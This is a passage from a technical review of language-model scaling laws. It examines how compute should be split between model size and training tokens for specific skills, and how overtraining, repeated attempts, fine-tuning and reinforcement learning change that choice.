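Czech and colleagues studied only loss, so extending their results to skills is an inference. An isoFLOP grid centred on the loss optimum is off-centre for any skill whose optimum is elsewhere. Reusing an earlier isoFLOP study to score such a skill therefore means fitting parabolas under the conditions where they are least reliable.

The pull towards the grid's centre would make the skill's optimum look closer to the loss optimum than it is. The effect is small in a noise-free grid. With both exponents at 0.31 and a narrow grid centred on models three times too large, the fitted optimum is about 4% too large.

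Noise is a bigger problem. The fitted optimum's distance from the grid's centre equals the parabola's slope at the centre divided by its curvature. If the true optimum is at the centre, an error in the curvature doesn't move the estimate, because the slope there is zero. If the true optimum is a factor of three away, overestimating the curvature by half makes the estimated size about 30% too small when the optimum is above the centre, or over 40% too large when it is below. Errors of this kind are plausible because small benchmarks are noisy.

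The offset may also change with budget, which would distort the estimated growth rate. Roberts and colleagues found that the gap between the knowledge optimum and the loss optimum was largest at small budgets. A practical fix is to fit the skill once on the existing runs, train a few more models at each budget around the estimated skill optimum, and fit again.

### Whether the curves flatten at large budgets

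Meta observed that isoFLOP curves flatten as the budget grows, which suggests that large developers need not worry much about the split between model size and data. The Chinchilla formula predicts this flattening. As the budget grows, the loss terms for limited model size and limited data shrink by the same factor at the best split, so a model size that is wrong by a given factor adds less loss. With the corrected constants, doubling the model size from its optimum adds 0.011 to the loss at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and 0.0023 at 3.8 × 10²⁵.

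But the share of compute wasted is 16% at both budgets. At the larger budget, the wrong split adds less loss, but each further reduction in loss takes more compute, and under this formula the two effects cancel exactly. At very large budgets, where almost all the remaining loss is irreducible, every split reaches nearly the same loss, as Czech and colleagues note, but the splits still differ in how much compute they need to reach a given loss. The choice of split therefore matters less at these budgets only if the developer doesn't value the small improvement that the wasted compute could have produced.

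If the noise in the loss stays constant, the fitted optimum also becomes less precise as the curve flattens. Czech and colleagues found no strong evidence that the noise changed with the budget in most of the six real isoFLOP experiments they examined.

Accuracy need not flatten in step with loss, as Roberts and colleagues suggested. The S-shaped conversion from the second section shows when the two would differ. Suppose the skill's answer loss follows the corrected Chinchilla law, and accuracy rises from 0% to 100% with steepness 10 and a midpoint at a loss of 2.2. The cost of doubling N from its best value is then:

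| Budget (FLOPs) | Best accuracy | Extra loss | Accuracy lost | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10¹⁹ | 1% | 0.025 | 0.3 points | 16% |
| 6 × 10²¹ | 57% | 0.011 | 2.7 points | 16% |
| 6 × 10²³ | 91% | 0.005 | 0.4 points | 16% |

The accuracy curve is flat while models can barely do the task, then steepens, then flattens again near the ceiling. Roberts and colleagues' suggestion is therefore right for a skill on the steep part of the curve. A developer who tests the split on small models with near-zero accuracy could wrongly conclude that it makes no difference. A wrong split wastes the same amount of compute whether performance is measured by accuracy or loss, because a smaller budget that matches one also matches the other.

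The predicted effect of a large miss depends more on the formula. The Chinchilla law predicts unlimited loss for extremely small or large models, while the law of Bryant and Liu caps it. Their law also implies that, with a fixed supply of distinct text, the best achievable loss gets worse once a model exceeds a critical size, even with unlimited compute. If a skill has little relevant text, a bigger budget might therefore not compensate for choosing a model that is far too large.

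## Why published recommendations for the same skill disagree

The two leaderboard studies recommend very different model sizes for common sense. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, Maia Polo and colleagues recommend 0.16 billion parameters for the skill that includes HellaSwag, while Cai and colleagues recommend 1.12 billion for a skill anchored to the same test. At around 2 × 10²³ FLOPs, they recommend 2.15 billion and 180 billion respectively. Yet the two groups share several researchers, use the same formula for skills and fit it to overlapping sets of models.

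The table puts their directions next to those from controlled training runs.

| Skill | Benchmarks | Study and method | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD, parts of MMLU | Roberts and colleagues, answer loss on a grid | parameter-heavy |
| Code | HumanEval, RepoBench and others | Roberts and colleagues, answer loss on a grid | token-heavy |
| Code | held-out code | *Scaling Laws for Code*, loss on 117 runs | token-heavy |
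| Recall and common sense | TriviaQA, HellaSwag | Nakamura and colleagues, experts added at a fixed D | more parameters help |
| School mathematics | GSM8K, GSM-Plus | Nakamura and colleagues, experts added at a fixed D | best near 20 tokens per total parameter |
| "Reasoning" | GSM8K, MATH, MMLU, BBH and others | Maia Polo and colleagues, leaderboard accuracy | parameter-heavy |
| "Knowledge" | ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande | Maia Polo and colleagues, leaderboard accuracy | token-heavy |
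| Mathematics | MATH | Cai and colleagues, leaderboard accuracy | token-heavy |
| Common sense | HellaSwag | Cai and colleagues, leaderboard accuracy | parameter-heavy |
| Logic and language | BBH | Cai and colleagues, leaderboard accuracy | parameter-heavy |
| Instruction following | IFEval | both leaderboard studies | token-heavy |

The recommendation for MATH also reverses between papers, in the opposite direction from HellaSwag's. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the recommended model has 0.93 billion parameters for Sloth's "Reasoning" skill and 0.07 billion for Cai and colleagues' mathematics skill.

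The labels also mean different things in different rows. Roberts and colleagues compare each skill with the loss optimum. In the leaderboard studies, "parameter-heavy" only means that the best model size is at the upper end of the allowed range. Sloth's best model for "Reasoning" at 10²¹ FLOPs is the largest allowed, but it is trained on about 190 tokens per parameter, so it is token-heavy by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

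### The claimed agreement with the controlled grid

Cai and colleagues say that their results align with those of Roberts and colleagues, because question-answering benchmarks "such as HellaSwag and BBH" favoured more parameters and MATH favoured more tokens. But elsewhere they describe BBH as a test of logical and linguistic reasoning. If BBH counts as reasoning, their two reasoning skills favour opposite allocations.

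Grouping BBH with question answering has some basis, since the skill anchored to BBH also has high loadings on MMLU and GPQA. But those two benchmarks test reasoning as well as facts, and Roberts and colleagues used only the factual subjects of MMLU.

The rest of the comparison is also inexact. HellaSwag doesn't test recall of facts, and none of the 12 leaderboard benchmarks tests programming, which is the only kind of reasoning tested in the controlled grid. The agreement therefore depends on treating HellaSwag as similar to TriviaQA, and MATH as similar to code.

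### Causes that cannot explain the HellaSwag reversal

The choice between accuracy and answer loss cannot explain the disagreement between the two leaderboard studies, because both use accuracy. The choice also seems to matter little elsewhere. Nakamura and colleagues recorded both measures for the same models. As they added experts, results on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved on both measures, while results on GSM8K got worse on both beyond a certain point.

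The budget range cannot explain the disagreement either, since the two studies already disagree at 10²¹ FLOPs. It does complicate comparisons with the controlled grid. Cai and colleagues' recommendations all use at least 150 billion tokens, but at the grid's smallest budget even a model with 40 million parameters could train on only 25 billion. The recommendations and the grid therefore cover mostly different combinations of N and D, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters for a skill can change between them. For example, the Chinchilla-type fit in *Scaling Laws for Code* implies that the best ratio for code rises from about 40 tokens per parameter at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to about 200 at 6 × 10²¹.

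Differences in what the skill labels cover are also unlikely to explain the disagreement on HellaSwag, because Sloth's "Knowledge" skill consists mainly of HellaSwag, ARC and Winogrande, and Cai and colleagues found that ARC and Winogrande depend mostly on their HellaSwag skill. The labels differ much more for mathematics. Sloth puts MATH and BBH into a single skill, while Cai and colleagues separate them and find that they favour opposite ends of the range. A combined skill could easily reflect BBH and the other reasoning tests instead of MATH.

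The limits on N and D can explain why the recommendations are so far apart, but not why one favours tokens and the other favours parameters. Maia Polo and colleagues describe "Knowledge" as highly influenced by both model size and tokens. When both slopes are steep, the best split depends on the small difference between them. A slight change in the data could reverse that difference and move the recommendation from one end of the range to the other. Sloth's slopes have no published standard errors, so the difference that favours tokens could be close to zero. The difference that favours parameters in Cai and colleagues' HellaSwag results is much clearer, at 4.6 standard errors by the earlier calculation.

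### Model families, recipes and post-training

The most plausible cause of the disagreement is how each study treats family intercepts. Cai and colleagues use random intercepts, so their estimates draw on comparisons between model families, which also reflect changes in training recipes over time. Sloth excludes those comparisons by giving each family a free intercept.

Mathematical text that developers added as they increased D could inflate the token slope for MATH. If that text displaced the everyday web pages that help with HellaSwag, the fit would also understate how much more tokens improve common sense. Together, these errors would produce both reversals.

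The explanation works better for mathematics than for common sense. In Cai and colleagues' fit, the token slope for mathematics exceeds the size slope by 0.34, and the earlier rough calculation gave a bias of 0.27 from better recipes. For HellaSwag, the size slope exceeds the token slope by 0.46. Recipes alone could produce that gap only if newer ones lowered common-sense skill by about 0.5 units a year at the same N and D. That seems unlikely, because developers were also improving their text filtering.

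Refitting the larger dataset with free intercepts would test the idea, and both groups have published their code. The two studies also differ in which models they include, how many skills they use and how they choose the rotation, so a proper test would change one of these at a time.

The effect of post-training is harder to assess. Maia Polo and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised reasoning scores in some model families and lowered them in others, while Cai and colleagues found that it may help slightly with mathematics. Tuning would change the best split only if its effect depended on N or D, and neither study shows whether it does.

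Even ordinary training settings can change how well a model does at one skill relative to another. When Nakamura and colleagues varied the learning rate and the initial parameter values, the gap between recall and reasoning changed much as it did when they added experts. Some differences between model families could therefore come from tuning rather than from N or D.

The same experiments provide the only controlled evidence on HellaSwag here, and they suggest an optimum between the published recommendations of 2.15 billion and 180 billion parameters. The error rate closely followed training loss, including at intermediate checkpoints, and hardly depended on what share of the experts each token used. If loss determines the HellaSwag score, the split that minimises loss is also the best split for HellaSwag. At the budgets for those two recommendations, both near 2 × 10²³ FLOPs, the 20-token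 rule gives a model of 40 to 46 billion parameters. The true optimum could be somewhat smaller or larger, because the error rate follows loss only approximately.

### How many facts fit in a parameter

Factual knowledge favours parameters, and the usual explanation is that a model has to store each fact separately. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store. They generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birth date and an employer, and trained models on them. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

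When the models saw each fact 1,000 times, they stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts stored 1.3 times less per parameter, counting all their parameters, although they used 8.8% of them at a time. This fits the finding that adding experts improves recall.

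Later work has not settled on one constant. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured about 3.6 bits per parameter in models trained on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorised random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, based on two earlier measurements. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) points out that such figures apply to well-trained models at particular dataset sizes and don't show how capacity changes as the dataset grows.

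The amount a model stores per parameter matters less for choosing an allocation than how that amount changes with exposure. If every model stored twice as much per parameter, the same split between parameters and tokens would still be best. But each additional exposure uses more tokens, so a fixed budget allows fewer parameters.

Other text in the training data changes this trade-off. Allen-Zhu and Li measured models' capacity for useful facts when seven of every eight tokens were useless "junk". Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, capacity was 20 times lower at 100 exposures, 3 times lower at 300, 1.5 times lower at 600 and 1.3 times lower at 1,000. The table applies these figures to four ways of spending the same compute on a set of facts too large for any of the models to store completely.

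| Exposures per fact | Model size | Bits stored, facts only | Bits stored, with seven-eighths junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 billion | 10 billion | 0.5 billion |
| 300 | 3.3 billion | not reported | 1.1 billion |
| 600 | 1.7 billion | not reported | 1.1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 2 billion | 0.8 billion |

The budget is the same within each column, but the mixed text, which is mostly junk, needs eight times as many tokens per exposure. The largest model stores five times as much as the smallest when trained on clean text, but stores the least of all the models when trained on mixed text. On the mixed text, the best split between parameters and tokens gives each fact several hundred exposures. The best way to improve recall of the same facts can therefore be more parameters on one corpus and more tokens on another.

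These numbers are extrapolated from smaller models and artificial text, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict what a real model will store. They are consistent with the finding by Roberts and colleagues that more relevant text makes the optimal model for a skill larger. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that putting a special marker in front of every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With that reduction, the 10-billion-parameter model would again be the best choice, storing 5 billion bits.

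The two leaderboard recommendations for HellaSwag at 10²¹ FLOPs differ by a factor of seven, far more than the shift of up to about 50% that Roberts and colleagues measured at their smallest budget.

### Whether code favours tokens because it compresses

Roberts and colleagues suspect that code is easier to compress than facts, which would explain why it needs fewer parameters. *Scaling Laws for Code* suggests that it also needs more tokens because public code repeats the same constructions, so a model must be trained on a lot of it to encounter anything new.

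Code is predictable. The best of the study's larger runs had a loss of 0.254, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 78% for the correct token. But predictability alone doesn't determine the best split between parameters and tokens. It could reduce the penalties for having few parameters and few tokens by the same proportion, which would leave the optimum unchanged.

The study reports that code benefits more from extra parameters than natural language does, and also needs more tokens per parameter. The fitted exponents explain how both can be true. In the study's Chinchilla-type fit, doubling the parameter count cuts the part of the loss due to limited model size by 29%, while doubling the number of training tokens cuts the part due to limited data by only 19%. Code models therefore gain a lot from each increase in size, but the loss due to size soon becomes small and the shortage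 of data becomes the main limit.

At a budget of 5.36 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a model with 2.27 billion parameters and 150 tokens per parameter had a lower loss than one with 6.37 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter (0.254 against 0.257). This supports using a smaller model with more tokens per parameter, but the benefit has a limit, since a third model with 424 tokens per parameter had a loss of 0.259.

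These models trained only on code, so a shortage of code in the mixture cannot explain their high ratio. In 234 further runs, adding natural language lowered the loss on code at small budgets and raised it at larger ones. The mixture effects that Roberts and colleagues measured at their smallest budget may therefore not carry over to larger models.

The growth rate is less certain than the direction. The exponents imply that the best N for code grows as C^0.38, but Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.53 for code in 2022. Neither group measured compressibility separately from other properties of code, so compressibility is a plausible explanation that has not been tested directly.

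### Reasoning on synthetic graphs

Experiments with artificial data can separate reasoning from recall, because the researchers know which answers a model has seen. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained models on knowledge graphs, lists of facts that each link two things by a relation. They then tested whether the models could infer missing links from the others. For example, if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, the models should infer that A is the grandfather of C. The models had to choose among ten options without writing out any steps.

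In one study of 13 model sizes, from 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters, long training gave the lowest loss on the test questions at an intermediate size, although the loss on the training facts kept falling as the models grew. The best size was larger for knowledge graphs with more facts, entities or kinds of relation, while the number of logical rules made little difference.

Across the synthetic graphs, the best model size rose by about 124 parameters for each bit of "graph search entropy" (0.008 bits per parameter), a measure of how much information a random walk through the graph produces. This relationship explained 85% of the variation in the best size and roughly predicted the best size for a real graph with about 310,000 facts.

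Every model in this experiment trained for the same number of steps, so the largest used over 4,000 times as much compute as the smallest. On graphs with 100,000 facts, 10,000 steps of 1,024 examples meant going through the same facts about 100 times. The larger models did worse because they overfitted, and Wang and colleagues say that larger models can match the best result if training stops early enough. The design therefore does not support the conclusion that reasoning needs data more than parameters.

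Wang and colleagues point out that the two studies count different kinds of information, so comparing their figures reveals little about the best split. The figures are 0.008 bits per parameter for reasoning and 2 for storage. Taken at face value, they would mean that reasoning needs 250 times as many parameters per bit, which could even support the opposite conclusion.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) gives stronger evidence that reasoning needs data. It studied GPT-2 models that answer questions by chaining facts together without writing out the steps. A 12-layer model needed five times as much training data for three-step questions as had been enough for two-step ones, and 20 times as much for four-step questions. Larger versions of GPT-2 also needed rapidly growing amounts of data as the number of steps rose, so extra parameters did not replace the data.

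In experiments that measured how much data each task needed, questions with more steps also required more layers. Two models with the same parameter count (N) but different depths could therefore differ in reasoning, and a fit based only on N and the amount of training data (D) cannot capture that difference. The experiments did not compare different splits of one compute budget.

### Which directions hold up

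There is good evidence that factual recall is parameter-heavy when it is measured by answer loss, the training text is rich in facts and the budget is no more than 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The evidence is weaker when recall is measured by accuracy. The fits by Krajewski and colleagues imply almost the same split between parameters and training data for TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, as for GSM8K, which tests school mathematics.

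Two independent sets of experiments, one of which also covers answer loss on ten benchmarks, found that minimising loss on code takes a relatively high ratio of training tokens to parameters. The accuracy results don't confirm this, because the same fits put the best ratios for the two programming tests on opposite sides of 20 tokens per parameter.

Both leaderboard studies find that instruction following favours tokens over parameters. However, their data overlap, and post-training affects this skill more than N or D does, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experiments would be. Both also find that BBH favours parameters, but Cai and colleagues' fit supports this only weakly.

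For mathematics, the leaderboard fits contradict each other, and the controlled mixture-of-experts runs did not test the trade-off between parameters (N) and training tokens (D). For common sense, the best guess is a split close to the one that minimises loss. A developer targeting either skill would do better to run a small grid on their own training text than to follow a published recommendation to favour N or D.

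## Testing a recommendation by training models outside the observed range

If a fit places the optimum outside the range of observed models, a developer can limit the recommendation to the edge of that range, but that doesn't show whether the fit is accurate beyond it. Training a few models outside the range and comparing their results with the forecast is more informative. Nicholas Roberts and colleagues did this in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They call their method train-to-test scaling because it chooses N and D together with the number of answers the finished model will generate for each question.

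### Why smaller models get more attempts

The group measures whether a model succeeds at least once in k attempts (pass@k). Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations. The k attempts together take about 2Nk operations for each token of the answer, assuming two operations per parameter. The group limits training compute and inference compute separately, so it cannot use compute saved in training for more attempts.

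With a sampling budget of S operations per token, a model gets k = S/(2N) attempts, and halving its size doubles that number. The main tests used a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and a sampling budget of 2 × 10⁹, which gives these options:

| Model size N | Training tokens D | Tokens per parameter | Attempts k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 million | 115 billion | 3,100 | 27 |
| 149 million | 29 billion | 190 | 6.7 |
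| 455 million | 9.4 billion | 21 | 2.2 |
| 901 million | 4.7 billion | 5 | 1.1 |

The cost 2Nk does not include working out which attempt succeeded, and that could be expensive when a small model produces 27 candidates.

### Two fits for success in k attempts

The first fit extends the additive power law to repeated attempts:

average of −log(pass@k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

If every model gets the same number of attempts, the last term is constant and the best split does not depend on k. The split changes only when k depends on N. Replacing k with S/(2N) turns the last term into G(2N/S)^γ, which rises with model size, and the best split then satisfies

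αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ.

Adding parameters now reduces the number of attempts as well as the number of training tokens, so the best model is smaller. If the training budget grows while S stays fixed, the data penalty shrinks towards zero but the penalty for few attempts does not. The best N therefore levels off, and nearly all further compute goes into training on more tokens.

The second fit predicts accuracy. It uses the Chinchilla formula to predict answer loss, then converts that loss to an average success rate per attempt. As the earlier two-problem example showed, this average does not determine pass@k. With an average of 20%, pass@10 is 89% if every question is equally hard, but only 46% if the questions' success rates follow a beta distribution with shape parameters 0.2 and 0.8, which makes most questions nearly impossible and a few easy. The fit therefore predicts both the mean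 and the spread of a beta distribution from the answer loss.

This second fit assumes that N and D matter only through answer loss, so again the shift comes almost entirely from the compute each attempt takes. Experiments with chess support this assumption. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of ten sizes on records of human games at 11 compute budgets and tested them on chess puzzles. At each budget, nearly the same split between N and D was best for validation loss, success in one attempt and success in 16 attempts. Models of every size got the same number of attempts.

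### The forecast and the models that tested it

The train-to-test group fitted both formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens of web text. Of these, 85 came from the earlier reanalysis of the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups. Both fits recommended much smaller models with far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the accuracy fit went further than the loss fit. The 85 models did not reach the recommended region, so the group added 21 heavily overtrained models, using the same settings.

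The models were tested on eight tasks. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, while ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA contain science questions. The other four are sets of 1,000 simple questions that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about facts, arithmetic, everyday causes and spatial relations.

To test the forecasts, the group refitted both formulas to the 85 existing models and predicted the results of the new ones. The average error was 2.8% for the loss fit and 8.4% for the accuracy fit, though these figures may not be comparable because the first fit predicts a log probability and the second an accuracy. Both fits overestimated how well the new models would do, which suggests the true optimum is somewhat less overtrained than forecast.

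The group also compared the best overtrained model for each task with what they call the Chinchilla-optimal model, at the same training and sampling budgets. The table gives pass@k, with model sizes in brackets.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 49.9% (37 million) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| OpenBookQA | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| SciQ | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
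| ARC-Easy | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Simple arithmetic | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Everyday causes | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
| Spatial relations | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |

Some of the scores are tiny because they measure the probability of producing the exact reference answer, not of choosing it from a list. The overtrained model scored highest on every task, by a factor of 1.8 to 5.8. Gaps this large are unlikely to come from picking the best of several models after seeing their scores.

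But the small models scored higher because they had more attempts. On OpenBookQA, dividing each score by the number of attempts gives a success rate of about 0.27% per attempt for the 901-million-parameter model and 0.05% for the 37-million-parameter model. The larger model was about five times as likely to be right on each attempt, but the smaller one had 24 times as many attempts. The larger model would be the better choice for a product that shows users only the first answer.

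The results confirm that the optimum moves towards smaller models, but they don't locate it. At this training budget, a model smaller than about 36 million parameters would need more than 120 billion tokens, the most the group used. That limit set the small end of the range, and the winner on six of the eight tasks was at or near it, so even smaller models might have done better. On five tasks, the comparison model was the largest in the grid.

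*InfoLaw* (2026) reported a similar result for loss. A law fitted to less overtrained runs predicted the loss of a new series of models, including one with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens, or about 530 tokens per parameter.

### From 10¹⁹ to 10²⁵ FLOPs

The train-to-test group also extrapolated to a training budget of 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 390,000 times the largest they tested. For this forecast, they set the sampling budget at 140 billion operations per token, which is what the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla uses for one attempt.

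That limit requires heavy overtraining even before any benchmark result is considered. A model with more than 70 billion parameters could not complete one attempt within it. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, a model of that size would train on 24 trillion tokens, or 340 tokens per parameter. The 20-token rule would give a 289-billion-parameter model, which would need four times the allowed sampling compute. Only the part of the recommendation above 340 tokens per parameter depends on the fits. A developer with a larger sampling budget would get a different answer.

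The models provide little evidence for a forecast so far outside their range. When Schaeffer and colleagues predicted the pass rates of the largest Pythia model from smaller runs, the forecasts became reliable only when the largest of those runs was within a factor of about 100 to 300 of the target's compute. Lourie and colleagues also urge care in extrapolating, but they found that scaling laws hold even at a few million parameters if researchers tune the training thoroughly. The train-to-test group did not tune its new models, and used the same settings for all of them.

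In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws* (2026), Roberts points out that a commercial model falls near the forecast. Liquid AI trained the 350-million-parameter LFM2.5-350M on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter. This shows that one company made a similar choice, perhaps for other reasons. To show that the choice was best, somebody would have to train a larger model on the same text with the same budget and compare the two.

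### Whether the optimum survives fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a model after its main training run (pretraining), and the best base model may not be the best after fine-tuning. The train-to-test group checked this on the three tasks that have training sets. They fine-tuned every model twice, once on questions and answers together and once on the answers alone. Each cell below compares the best overtrained model with the Chinchilla-optimal one.

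| Task | Questions and answers | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 2.8% against 0.45% | 2.6% against 0.38% |
| SciQ | 56.1% against 29.0% | 66.8% against 57.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 5.6% against 1.5% | 8.2% against 3.4% |

The overtrained models still performed better, and the recommended number of tokens per parameter fell somewhat but stayed well above 20. However, the group tested each model only on the task they had fine-tuned it for, so the results don't show how much fine-tuning reduced its other abilities. They also used one learning rate for all models, although the best learning rate can depend on how long a model has been trained.

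*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that extra pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% lower on science questions. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, perhaps because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter at that size.

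These checkpoints came from a single run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in tokens. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by training small models separately on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. Adding the same amount of random noise to the parameters did more damage to models that had trained for longer. When they chose the best learning rate for each fine-tuning run, long pretraining eventually harmed performance on the fine-tuned task on only two of six datasets, both for classification. With mathematics and code, it harmed the model's predictions on general text.

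Losing other abilities may not matter much to a developer who cares about only one skill, but instruction following is a more worrying case. Under the leaderboard fit by Cai and colleagues, the recommended allocation for this skill at 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs is 1.06 billion parameters and 2.52 trillion tokens. That is almost exactly where OLMo-1B started to get worse after instruction tuning.

Later papers attribute much of the harm to how developers train the base model, not only to the number of tokens. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) blame lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which they argue moves the model into a sharper region of the loss, where a small parameter change does more damage. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting after fine-tuning rose suddenly at the point where its developers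 began lowering the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this link is correlational.

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy by keeping the learning rate constant. Their 8-billion-parameter model had a validation loss 0.127 higher than the best model with a falling learning rate, but scored 1.1 points higher after fine-tuning. The advantage was 0.7 points for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. They compared schedules at the same number of tokens, so the results don't show whether a constant rate would let developers keep adding tokens without harm.

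*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), from members of Springer's group, provides better evidence on that. It tested a pretraining optimizer that steers training towards flat regions of the loss. When a model with 60 million parameters, pretrained this way on 192 billion tokens, was fine-tuned on code, its loss on general text rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 after pretraining with the standard optimizer. The advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. The optimizer roughly doubles the compute needed for each training step, which would be a serious drawback under a fixed budget, but using it only near the end of pretraining kept much of the benefit.

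Other settings can also reverse the ranking of base models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning.

Of these experiments, only the train-to-test study compared different splits of one compute budget. Springer and colleagues kept N fixed and added tokens, so their longer runs also used more compute. Still, their results are a reason to distrust any recommendation of thousands of tokens per parameter based only on base models. The size of the risk depends on the developer's recipe, so it makes sense to fine-tune the candidates before choosing between them.

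### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts and the developer trains it to make the successful ones more likely. Shen and colleagues trained their chess models this way, using 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. They found that a model's pretraining loss predicted its score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that models pretrained on more tokens improved faster.

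They used these two relationships to search for the best model size, token count and amount of reinforcement learning at each total budget. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the budget and the best model size grew. Within the pretraining budget, the best number of tokens did not differ systematically from the Chinchilla optimum for the chess data.

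Extra tokens made reinforcement learning faster, but faster improvement is not an advantage in itself. In the fitted law, two models with the same loss have the same predicted score after 10²⁰ FLOPs of reinforcement learning, so the one that improves faster must have a lower predicted score after any smaller amount of reinforcement learning.

The chess result is compatible with the forecast of heavy overtraining, because Shen and colleagues did not count the compute that a finished model uses on its attempts. But reinforcement learning complicates the forecast, because it raised the chance of success in one attempt throughout, while success in 16 attempts hardly improved for the larger models and sometimes got worse. In his talk, Roberts accepts that the train-to-test laws don't model the amount of post-training.

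Shen and colleagues found the same two relationships in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. They used at most 200 tokens per parameter, far fewer than OLMo-1B had been trained on when its performance declined, and trained only one model size, so this experiment cannot show which split is best.

*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) reports that the best allocation of a fixed reinforcement-learning budget could differ depending on whether the researchers scored models by the training reward, accuracy in one attempt or the quality of the reasoning.

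### A same-budget test for one skill

A developer with a skill-specific recommendation can test it before committing to the final run. The test compares the loss-optimal and skill-optimal configurations at a budget larger than any in the fit but small enough to repeat. Suppose the fit uses runs of up to 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and predicts that the best model for the skill is twice the size of the loss optimum. At 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the developer could train these three configurations:

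| Configuration | Model size N | Training tokens D |
|---|---|---|
| Loss optimum | 2.2 billion | 45 billion |
| Skill optimum | 4.5 billion | 22 billion |
| Beyond the skill optimum | 8.9 billion | 11 billion |

The test includes a third configuration because the second model beating the first would show only that larger models are better. If the third model beats the second, the fitted optimum is wrong.

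All runs should use the same text mixture, but each configuration should have its own tuned learning rate and a schedule that matches the length of the run. If the product will be a fine-tuned model, the developer should fine-tune every candidate and tune the learning rate for each one. If users will get several attempts, the number of attempts each model gets in the test should reflect what it costs to run.

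Each configuration needs several runs with different random seeds, because the expected differences are small. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), two curves appeared to cross, but after repeating the end of each run with three seeds, the researchers decided they could not make a strong claim. Running three seeds for each of the three configurations would take 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 0.5% of a final run of 10²⁴ FLOPs.

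The developer should score the models on benchmarks of the skill that it did not use in the fit. Every model should answer the same questions, so that question difficulty affects them all equally. Answer loss can again be the main measure, with accuracy as a check.

Before training, the developer should write down the predicted difference and the result that would reject it. Say the fit predicts that the skill-optimal model's answer loss will be 0.016 lower than the loss-optimal model's. That is about what a twofold error in N costs at this budget under the corrected Chinchilla law. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.005, three runs of each configuration give a 95% interval of about ±0.011 around the measured difference. The rule could then be:

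| Measured advantage of the skill optimum | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Below 0.005 | Reject the fit |
| 0.005 to 0.011 | Undecided, so train more seeds |
| Above 0.011 | The skill-optimal split is better than the loss-optimal one |

An advantage above 0.027 would also contradict the forecast, but the developer would still prefer the skill-optimal split. If the prediction has its own standard error, the interval should account for it, which makes the fit harder to reject.

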